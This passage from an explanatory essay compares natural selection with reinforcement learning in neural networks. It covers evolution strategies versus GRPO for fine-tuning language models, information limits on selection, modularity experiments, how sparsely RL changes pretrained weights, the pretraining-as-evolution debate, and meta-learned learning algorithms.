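The result removes one common objection to the analogy by showing that blind mutation and calculated gradients can move a network in the same average direction. The two methods can still differ greatly in efficiency. When the procedure rejects every harmful mutation, the formulas imply that a network with a million weights moves about 0.4*σ* downhill per step and about 700*σ* in random directions. The proof covers only a single network with a fixed design. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated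 schemes, with interacting populations or mutations to a network's layout, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### Fine-tuning language models with random changes

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search to adjust all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 noisy copies per step. Until recently, most researchers thought that language models had too many weights for it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues compared it with two policy gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group's average.

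| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (better of two group sizes) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for the better GRPO setting. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense unless they added a penalty for straying from the original model. This did not happen with evolution strategies, even without the penalty.

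Later work has not confirmed so large a lead. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies scored within three to four points of GRPO on two smaller models, and disputes their advantage on Countdown. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same task scored 75.1% after 100 steps of evolution strategies, 78.6% after 300 steps and 74.5% with GRPO.

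After training on four tasks in a row, Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies had moved the network 94 times as far from its starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies left only 2%. They attribute the difference to a random walk, because most directions in the space of weights have almost no effect on the task and the noise in those directions never averages out completely. With their settings, a pure random walk would cover a distance of about 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. They measured 87.28 and 173.00.

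Almost all of the movement was therefore noise, but the small remainder was enough to match GRPO. This resembles genetic drift, in which gene frequencies change by chance. Drift is weaker in larger populations, and the squared distance of the random walk likewise shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of copies.

Researchers disagree about whether all this movement in the weights damages a model's other abilities. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that the improvement came from only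 a small fraction of the weight changes, the larger ones.

Ba and colleagues also found that the two methods affect the variety of a model's answers differently. GRPO improved the model's first answer more, but evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. In their easier setting, GRPO left the model worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Barzdukas and colleagues give a possible reason in a proof about a simplified mixture of fixed policies. When two policies tie for the highest reward, the ordinary gradient increases the relative lead of whichever was more common at the start, whereas the replicator equation preserves their ratio. Training with the ordinary gradient could therefore make a correct but unusual line of reasoning rarer relative to a more common one that also works.

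Sarkar and colleagues used simplified perturbations that take up much less memory, which let them test a much larger population of more than a million at a time. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that under a simplified model this shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a network layer 4,096 units wide. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from scratch without calculating any gradients, and it reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer trained by gradient descent reached 3.58, but the two networks had different designs, and the evolutionary run tested up to a million variants on every small batch of data. The result shows that the method can work for pretraining but doesn't establish that it is efficient.

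### Where the likeness fails

Natural selection and reinforcement learning differ most in how they assign credit. If a fox leaves many cubs, all its genes benefit, including those that did nothing to help. GRPO is nearly as crude about actions, since it gives every word in a response the same credit, but it then calculates how each weight affected the probability of that response. Natural selection has no equivalent calculation. Sexual reproduction partly makes up for this by shuffling genes into new combinations, so over many generations a gene's average success depends less on the genes it started alongside. Evolution strategies identify useful changes in much the same statistical way, by testing each change alongside many random sets of others.

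An ordinary training run also has only one current set of weights, while a population can hold several different solutions. Some developers now train populations of models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains several models side by side, replaces some of them during the run and mutates their training settings. Going from 8 models to 16 raised the best test score from 79.36% to 80.96%. This method is closer to natural selection than evolution strategies are, though its mutations don't change the models' weights directly.

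Recombination is harder to imitate because two networks may store the same skill in incompatible ways. Hoy and colleagues did find that networks halfway between their GRPO and evolution-strategies solutions worked about as well as either solution. But both solutions started from the same pretrained model, so they were more like close relatives than members of a varied population.

A genome also affects an animal's behaviour indirectly, through a body that has to grow. Changing a weight alters a network's output immediately, whereas changing a gene may affect how cells divide in several organs, and the animal then spends months or years learning before it reproduces. Selection therefore acts on the results of growth and learning together. The closest equivalent in machine learning is an outer loop that scores each candidate only after it has been trained, as in the experiments by Singh and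 colleagues on inherited rewards. A single reinforcement learning run has no inner stage of learning unless the network also learns while it is in use.

Finally, an organism's fitness often depends on what others are doing. In a population that plays rock-paper-scissors, paper does well while rock is common and badly once scissors have spread. The replicator equation allows for this because *f*ᵢ can depend on all the shares, and the population may then cycle between strategies without improving. An agent's reward depends on others in a similar way when it trains against copies of itself, but not when it plays Pac-Man with fixed rules for scoring points. Self-play therefore resembles natural selection more closely in this respect.

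### How much information each process can supply

An episode that ends in a pass or a fail supplies at most one bit of information about what earns reward, and it reaches one bit only if both results are equally likely. If a proportion *q* of attempts succeed, the average information per episode is −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits. At a success rate of 1%, that is about 0.08 bits. With eight responses per prompt, all eight would fail 92% of the time, and a group in which every response gets the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal.

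Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients in a network, doesn't raise this limit. It can use one bit of reward to change billions of weights, but the pattern of those changes comes from the network's existing weights and the response it happened to produce. More detailed scores can supply more information per episode.

A similar limit applies to natural selection. If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i* before selection and *p*ᵢ′ is its share afterwards, the information gained is Σᵢ *p*ᵢ′ log₂(*p*ᵢ′/*p*ᵢ) bits. If a fraction *s* of the offspring survive and then reproduce equally, no type's share can grow by more than a factor of 1/*s*, so the gain is at most log₂(1/*s*) bits per generation. The limit is one bit if half survive and three bits if one in eight survives. Weak selection gains far less, about 0.0016 bits in the foxes' first generation.

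One bit can still bring a lot of improvement when selection acts on many genes at once. For example, a population might have 10,000 genes that each come in a good and a bad version, equally common and independently inherited. If only the half of the population with the most good versions survives, the average number of good versions per individual rises by about 40, although the good version of each gene becomes only 0.4 percentage points more common. Recombination then creates new combinations for selection to act on. Without it, the survivors' descendants could only repeat existing combinations until new mutations appeared.

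The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or a little under 0.8 gigabytes. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 16,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The genome therefore cannot list each of the brain's connections, whereas the outer algorithm that trains a network can set every weight individually.

Selection could have supplied much less information during recent human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly 250,000 generations ago, and at one bit per generation that comes to about 30 kilobytes. Stronger selection would raise the figure, but probably not by much, because three bits per generation would already require seven out of eight offspring to die or fail to reproduce.

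These limits are compatible with a modest version of the structural analogy. Byrnes guessed that specifying the layout of the neocortex takes a few thousand bits at most. A reinforcement learning run of 100,000 episodes could supply up to 8,000 bits even at a success rate of 1%, which would be enough for that layout. It would be far too little to specify everything inside the regions, which Ngo also expected training to determine. For that, training would need many more episodes, more informative rewards or a network that had already learned most of the detail from other data.

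## What shapes the large-scale structure of a trained network

Researchers can use limits on information to work out what reinforcement learning could specify, but they can also look inside trained networks. What they should look for depends on what "large-scale structure" means. It could mean the wiring plan (the parts of a network and how they connect), specialised regions such as the area of the brain that responds to faces, or the division of labour among features, which are the signals that single neurons or small groups carry. For example, one neuron might signal that a face is symmetrical, or the network might process the left and right halves separately.

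Different processes supply these kinds of structure in different systems.

| Kind of structure | Language model | Agent trained by reinforcement learning from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring plan | Engineers, sometimes with automated tuning | Engineers, sometimes with automated tuning |
| Specialised regions | Mostly pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| Division of labour among features | Mostly pretraining, with later adjustments by reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |

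Ngo's example of vision layers and a language module concerns specialised regions, while much of Byrnes's reply concerns the wiring plan.

### The wiring plan

Once engineers have fixed a network's layers and connections, gradient descent can weaken a connection almost to nothing, but it can't add a layer.

Byrnes compared the layout of the neocortex to the choices engineers make when designing an image-recognition network, such as the size of the image patch that feeds each unit. A rough calculation supports his guess that a few thousand bits at most would specify the layout. If the neocortex has 180 regions and each gets its main input from two others, naming those two takes about 15 bits per region, or 2,700 bits in total. Even recording whether each of the 32,220 possible one-way links exists would take only about 4 kilobytes.

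People can supply that much. Byrnes gave the example of U-Net, a network design for dividing an image into its parts. He supposed that somebody had thought about what would suit the task and then adjusted the design by trial and error.

This is a good answer for the wiring plan, which reinforcement learning doesn't choose in ordinary training. But counting the links between regions doesn't address Ngo's stronger claim about how each module works internally.

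### Specialised regions and the cost of connections

Trained networks do develop specialised parts. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a 2019 review, describes networks whose neurons came to resemble those in the brain areas that do the same job. In networks trained to classify images, the resemblance extends across several stages of visual processing. Some networks trained to navigate develop units that resemble animals' grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. Nobody designed these features by hand. However, an image classifier usually learns from labelled examples, not rewards, and it doesn't process language, so it can't show whether language and vision would separate. The findings show that training can produce specialised features, but not that reinforcement learning produces Ngo's separate regions.

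An older experiment on simulated evolution suggests that success at a task may not be enough to produce separate regions in a network. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns counted as an object, and the networks had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. A person would naturally check each side separately and then combine the answers.

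In one version of the experiment, networks that gave more correct answers to the 256 possible patterns tended to have more offspring. In the other, selection also favoured shorter connections a quarter of the time. Clune and colleagues ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations. They measured modularity with a score called *Q*, which compares the number of connections inside a network's modules with the number expected in a random network.

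| Result | Selection for performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when the question changed from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Selecting for performance alone didn't favour modules because many tangled networks also solved the task perfectly. Among the networks that performed well, those with the lowest penalty for connections were modular, so the penalty pushed the population towards modularity. It didn't matter much whether the penalty depended on the length of the connections or only on their number. It also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that needed information from all the pixels at once. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues,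 2015) reports that the same penalty also produced modules arranged in a hierarchy, while networks without it did not become hierarchical even on a hierarchical task.

Modularity can also arise without a penalty on connections. Earlier simulations had produced modules by repeatedly changing the goal while keeping its subproblems the same, and Clune and colleagues got the highest modularity when they combined the two pressures. Their result still complicates the structural analogy, because a brain's wiring uses material and energy and delays signals, while a typical reward for a correct answer includes no penalty for wiring. Many developers use weight decay, which gradually shrinks weights towards zero, but it doesn't penalise connections for being long. If the physical constraints on wiring explain much of the brain's modular layout, reinforcement learning could produce the same behaviour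 as evolution without producing a similar layout.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of networks that behave identically but are organised differently inside. The study used networks from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. Visitors chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next set. Visitors had no fixed target, so someone breeding a picture of an egg might notice that a mutation looked like a teapot and pursue that instead.

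A small neural network drew each picture by calculating every pixel's colour from its horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre. The algorithm could add neurons and connections as well as change weights, so the networks grew over the generations. Researchers can also draw the activity of every internal neuron as a picture, which shows how the network builds its final image.

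Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that generates an image of a skull and rewrote it as an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce images that look the same.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons represent the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one particular weight smoothly opens the mouth. The trained network shows no symmetry until its output layer. Neurons in its earlier layers show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and changing a weight almost always distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

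Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one part could, such as drawing each half of the face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3, for instance, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is weak evidence, because a model can make inconsistent mistakes for many reasons.

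The two networks in the skull experiment differed in more than how their weights were changed. Picbreeder grew its networks from simpler ones, with no set goal, as people chose the images they liked, whereas gradient descent trained a network of fixed design to copy a finished picture. Kumar and colleagues say they do not blame gradient descent in general, and they expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations too when they pursue a single fixed target. Neither network was trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment is best read as a warning that one search can produce the right behaviour without the internal organisation that another would have produced.

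Later work suggests that gradient descent can produce more regular features. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, randomised most of its weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of its internal features came out symmetrical. They also repeatedly removed neurons from densely connected networks when those neurons closely resembled others in the same layer, which in one case cut the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The remaining features were more regular.

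Do and colleagues compared networks by changing one weight at a time and using an AI model to judge whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut down to the same size by three standard methods scored zero for all three test pictures, while those produced by the new method scored above zero, so it seems to matter which connections remain, not just how many. The score was highest at a particular number of layers, which differed between pictures, and fell quickly in both deeper and shallower networks. People have a larger role here than in Ngo's account, because a good wiring plan made it easier for training to organise the features.

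Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried a different remedy that doesn't change the network's wiring. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the original network's internal activity, and trained the original both to do its task and to keep that activity easy to compress. Regular patterns compress better than irregular ones, so this encourages symmetry and reuse. When they trained a network this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, its internal features became visibly more regular.

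They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Small Transformers often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, the added goal cut the median number of training steps the Transformer needed to solve new examples by a factor of about 12. Without weight decay, the factor could exceed 100. These figures include only the Transformer's own steps, so they don't establish how much total computation the method saves.

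The group included Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who had also worked on the skull experiment. The results of that experiment suggested that good organisation might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but Sheppard and colleagues now think a suitable addition to ordinary training may be enough.

Internal organisation also affects what a network can learn next. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, started with the function *y* = |*x*|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some networks by hand to represent the symmetry once, so that changing a single weight makes both arms steeper, and trained others to learn the same V by gradient descent. Lehman and Stanley then repeatedly trained all the networks towards a different slope and back, using only the right-hand side, and checked the effect on the left.

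The hand-built networks forgot much less, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage in tests with pictures. The advantage depended on what the networks were trained on next, since an asymmetrical target or too large a jump in the slope could still break their organisation. Both tests used networks that are tiny compared with a language model, but the results matter for Ngo's forecast of networks that keep changing their weights while in use, because such networks would benefit from an organisation that lets them learn something new without damaging what they have already learned.

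### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Language models allow a more direct test of reinforcement learning's role. Developers usually apply it to a network that pretraining has already organised, so researchers can compare the weights before and after.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many weights changed during training, across ten models and seven training methods. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights in the published models effectively unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model for more than 8,000 steps, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

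Nearly all the network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that connect its layers, changed to a similar extent. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but let only the previously changed weights change again. The resulting models had nearly the same weights as the originals and performed at least as well overall. When the team trained a model twice with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

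Mukherjee and colleagues traced this pattern mainly to the training data, so it may not mean that reinforcement learning edits a small network within the large one. A model needs to change less when it learns from answers similar to those it already produces. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while a preference-training method on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

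Number formats explain much of the remaining sparsity in weight updates. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant decimal digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that reinforcement learning computes a change to about 99% of the weights at every step, but about 99% of the weights are unchanged after rounding to bfloat16.

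This happens because a change must be larger than about 1/256 of a weight to show up in this format. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, which is 26 times too small to show up. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small changes can add up until they are visible. Miahi and Belilovsky cite other work in which the apparent sparsity disappeared when the whole training run used a more precise format.

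Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also consider the sparsity a surface artefact. Using a test designed for bfloat16, they found more changed weights than Mukherjee and colleagues had, though reinforcement learning still changed far fewer than supervised fine-tuning did.

| Measurement | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
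| Mukherjee and colleagues, whole training runs | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole training runs | 36–92% | 0.6–19% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, one training step | About 99% | Not measured |

The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from two models trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Long training on varied tasks may therefore change a network more than the early results suggested.

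Zhu and colleagues then compared five versions of the same pretrained model that had gone through reinforcement learning with different data and methods. The visible changes tended to fall in the same bands of the weight matrices. When the researchers rearranged a model's weights without changing its behaviour, the changes no longer showed the same overlap, so their location must have depended on how pretraining had arranged the weights. Reinforcement learning also mostly avoided the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effects, while supervised fine-tuning altered them much more.

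The finding that reinforcement learning follows and largely preserves the arrangement left by pretraining is stronger evidence against the structural analogy than a count of changed weights, at least for these models. Many changes can leave a network's organisation much as it was, while a few well-placed ones could in principle redirect it. The evolution strategies described earlier moved almost every weight, mostly by random drift, and still reached about the same accuracy as GRPO.

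*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does, but describes its updates as focused on a few key neurons, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues emphasised how evenly the changes were spread across layers. Both could be right, since every layer might contain a few neurons that change a lot. Neither result resembles the growth of a new language or vision region.

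### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning might preserve a network's layout and still teach it something new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models (the versions without that training) when each had a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had a large number of attempts.

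Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. With 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving any given problem at least once. If reinforcement learning makes the model solve 70% of the problems every time and the rest never, its score on the first attempt rises from 2% to 70%, but it stays at 70% however many attempts the model gets. The training has made the model far more useful while reducing the range of problems it can solve.

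The paper also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly brought out existing abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, could add new ones.

The test is less reliable when problems have short answers, because a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Its interpretation also depends on how one defines an ability, since a solution that a model produces once in a thousand attempts is of little practical use. Natural selection works by making rare variants common, so making rare abilities common is compatible with a comparison to selection, but it does not build the network that has those abilities.

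*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if problems are presented in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This could work because a model that always fails a hard problem gets no useful signal from it, but may start to succeed occasionally after practising easier versions. A limit found with one fixed set of problems may therefore reflect the choice of problems as well as the training method.

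### Why some people give evolution's role to pretraining

If pretraining supplies most of a language model's organisation, it may be a better counterpart of evolution than reinforcement learning is. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, made this comparison in 2025, calling pretraining "our crappy evolution" in a text reposted by MarketNews. He argues that a network with billions of weights needs a lot of detailed information before it can do anything useful, and that rewards alone supply too little. Animals get their starting point from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on large amounts of internet text and then use reinforcement learning.

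Karpathy doesn't think the two processes are alike. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that developers train models to imitate people and the data they have put online, not "by evolution". Karpathy calls the resulting models ghosts or spirits rather than animals, though he thinks it would be good to make them more animal-like over time.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises an October 2025 interview in which Patel objected that evolution passes on surprisingly little information. Patel put human DNA at 3 gigabytes, which counts each letter as a full byte, and argued that evolution supplies an algorithm for learning during life more than it supplies knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA is miraculously compressed and includes learning algorithms, but said the aim was to build something useful, not an animal.

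Richard Sutton, author of the "Bitter Lesson", argued that AI should learn from its own experience, as animals do. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karpathy replies that animals don't learn the way Sutton suggests because they depend on evolution as an outer loop, and that they use reinforcement learning only for things like motor skills. Mowshowitz thinks people also use it for intellectual tasks. Sutton's position remains a serious challenge to the pretraining comparison, because predicting human text is very different from acting in the world and learning from the results. If intelligence requires that kind of experience, pretraining may be the wrong place to start, even if it is a good substitute for the information evolution provides.

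The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had already argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that much of animal behavior is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still build burrows like those of their biological parents. A species that can do nearly everything at birth has an advantage over one that needs a month of learning to perform equally well.

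Zador accepts that learning matters. A young rat's brain, for example, is innately prepared to form a map of its surroundings, but the rat has to explore to fill it in. Primates have brain circuitry for recognising faces but learn the particular faces they meet. Artificial networks lack this inheritance, and researchers tend to call every change in a network's weights "learning". Zador's account suggests that some of this training has to do what evolution did for animals, as Amodei also argues.

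But Zador points out that evolution, unlike pretraining, has to compress what it passes on. A genome can't list every connection in a large brain, so it encodes rules for wiring instead. He calls this the genomic bottleneck and thinks the compression helps animals learn quickly. The later stages of training inherit every pretrained weight, and a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, about twenty times as much as the human genome.

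This supports Patel's distinction between knowledge and learning algorithms, though not completely. Pretraining gives a model far more facts than any genome could hold, but it also gives the model the ability to learn in context. The pretraining text also records discoveries that people made during their lives and passed on through culture. A pretrained model therefore starts with some things that animals get from evolution and others that people get from parents, schools and books.

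## Whether automated search can produce learning algorithms

Language models can learn in context, so gradient descent has evidently produced a learner of some kind. Byrnes did not count this as an exception when he wrote in 2021 that people had invented and programmed every well-known learning algorithm. An automated search could produce an exception by training a network that learns new tasks while its weights stay fixed, or by finding an explicit rule for training other networks. By Byrnes's test, either would count if the search did most of the design work and people could not explain why the result learns.

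### A learner inside a trained network

The recurrent networks in Clune's account are examples of meta-reinforcement learning, in which a reinforcement learning method trains a network to do reinforcement learning of its own. Duan and colleagues (*RL²*, 2016) and Wang and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*, 2016) both trained such networks. At each step the network receives its last action and reward, so its internal activity can keep a record of what it has tried and what happened.

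The two kinds of learning run at different speeds. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in RL² the weights change only once every *K* episodes of a task, while the activity changes all the time. The weights are trained to maximize total reward over all *K* episodes. A network that explores early can use what it finds in later episodes, so training encourages exploration without a programmer specifying how to explore.

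In one game that Wang and colleagues used, the networks had eleven levers and five pulls. One of the first ten levers, picked at random for each game, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a payment of 0.2 meant that lever 2 was the winner. The trained networks learned to pull the eleventh lever first, though it never pays more than a losing lever, and then to pull the winner four times. That strategy earns 20.55 on average. Trying the first ten levers one by one, and staying with the winner once found, earns an average of 11. The weights did not change during these test games, so the networks must have stored the winning lever's identity in their activity.

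*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) points out that a flexible enough network, trained perfectly, would approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best possible use of the evidence given how common each kind of task is. It is optimal only for that mix of tasks. If the clue was always on the eleventh lever in training, nothing would have taught the network to look for it on the third.

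In 2018 Wang and other colleagues proposed that the brain does something similar, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex to act as a second, faster learner. If they are right, both loops run within one lifetime, so an outer algorithm that produces a learner need not correspond to evolution. That would weaken one reason for preferring the structural analogy.

By Byrnes's test, these networks are a small success for automated search. People wrote the training method, chose a recurrent network and invented the games, but training produced the strategy and stored it in weights that nobody can read as instructions. People can still describe what the lever-pulling network does because the game is simple. Byrnes doubted that the same approach would work for a learner as capable as a person.

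### The quarrel over GPT-3

GPT-3 raised the question on a larger scale because it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability known as few-shot learning. Byrnes described GPT-3 as two algorithms. The outer one edits the weights during training, and the inner one edits the activations, the temporary values the network calculates as it reads. He was very impressed by how much knowledge the outer algorithm could build up in the weights, but he doubted that the inner one could do the same with activations.

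Byrnes illustrated the difference with a banana hat. Someone who has never seen one would immediately know how to handle it and roughly what it weighs, by combining what they already know about bananas and hats. He thinks the brain can do this without changing its synapses, but that learning linear algebra requires changing them, because it involves too many new concepts that build on one another. He compared GPT-3's use of its prompt to the first kind of thinking.

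He based his objection on this difference, arguing that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice, once in the weights and once in the activations. He also thought it rather weird to split a world model between the two.

Rohin Shah replied that the argument makes sense for people but not necessarily for AI. A recurrent network with a very large hidden state could use that state as its synapses. Its weights might then contain general reasoning abilities, while most facts went into memory. Shah also thought that talking about synapses described learning at the wrong level. Saying that a computer program works by changing values in memory explains little about what the program does. He thought that describing changes in synapses explained similarly little about how people learn once they have schools, courses and practice exercises.

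Byrnes suspected that activations could hold much less information than weights, and a rough calculation for GPT-3 supports this. The model stores about 2.4 million numbers for every token in its context, or 4.8 billion for a full context of 2,048 tokens, compared with 175 billion weights. The 4.8 billion figure overstates how much the model can learn from a prompt, because those numbers are all determined by the weights and the text, and 2,048 tokens of text contain at most about 4 kilobytes of information. A million tokens contain at most about 2 megabytes, enough for a few textbooks. With a context that long, capacity alone would no longer stop a model from learning a subject in context, though it might still fail to organise the material.

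Researchers now use in-context learning for work that Byrnes would count as research. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3-mini to propose learning algorithms, each time showing it how its earlier proposals had performed. It found effective ones after relatively few trials, as long as it started from a good algorithm.

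In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a permanent record of each attempt, containing the code, test logs, scores and notes about the problem. Their system has two agents built on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One edits the code of a program that learns to solve optimisation problems, and the other edits the instructions that both agents follow. In 100 rounds, the system turned a deliberately naive program into versions that outperformed leading human-designed ones on three kinds of problem in the researchers' own tests. The agents did this by editing files, without training the language model.

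In 2021 Byrnes had a strong hunch that an AI would be little help with alignment research unless it could add to its own structured knowledge, for example by recording that an idea had already failed. The saved files in this system store such knowledge outside the network, much as Shah expected. But a hundred automatically scored attempts at one kind of program are very little experience compared with years in a job. The experiment is also too short to test Byrnes's prediction that an external memory would become harder to use as it grew.

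### Evolving a loss function

The other route is to search for the learning rule itself. AutoML-Zero, a system that Google researchers described in 2020, started with empty programs. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. An evolutionary algorithm filled these parts with basic mathematical operations and kept mutating the better programs. On small image-classification tasks, it rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent.

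Here the search produced almost the whole algorithm, although people had chosen the three-part layout, the operations and the tasks. People could read the result after some work. This is good evidence that a search can assemble a learning algorithm from simple pieces, but researchers had already known about this algorithm for decades.

Co-Reyes and Miao (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a similar search for reinforcement learning. It looked for a loss function, the formula that training tries to make as small as possible. Their starting point was DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. DQN estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and compares that estimate with what happens next. The difference is

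δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *r* is the reward received, *s*′ is the next situation, *a*′ is an action available there and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the network expects 10 points from a move, receives 1 point and now expects 12 from the best next move. With a discount of 0.9, the estimate should have been 11.8, so δ is 1.8. DQN's loss is δ². Learning from the gap between successive predictions in this way is called temporal-difference learning.

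The search represented each loss function as a graph of mathematical operations and kept a population of about 300. It first tested each candidate on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and scored it zero if it failed. Those that passed went on to harder tasks, and the search mutated the more promising ones. Good loss functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, which took about three days on ordinary processors.

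When the search started from scratch, it rediscovered temporal-difference learning. When the initial population included DQN, the search consistently produced two new loss functions. The simpler one, DQNReg, adds a penalty proportional to *Q*(*s*, *a*), which counteracts DQN's tendency to overestimate reward. DQNReg also worked on Atari games, although the search had used no tasks with images. It scored 65,516 on RoadRunner, compared with 39,544 for DQN.

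Byrnes replied that he had expected this. To run the winning algorithm, he would first have to write probably thousands of lines of code, based on human knowledge of reinforcement learning, for how the agent picks actions, stores its experience and learns by gradient descent. He would then add the loss function, which by his calculation contains at most 104 bits of information, or 13 characters of plain text. The rediscovery of temporal-difference learning didn't surprise him either, because the search covered fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ possible loss functions and the researchers had deliberately made sure that existing algorithms were among them.

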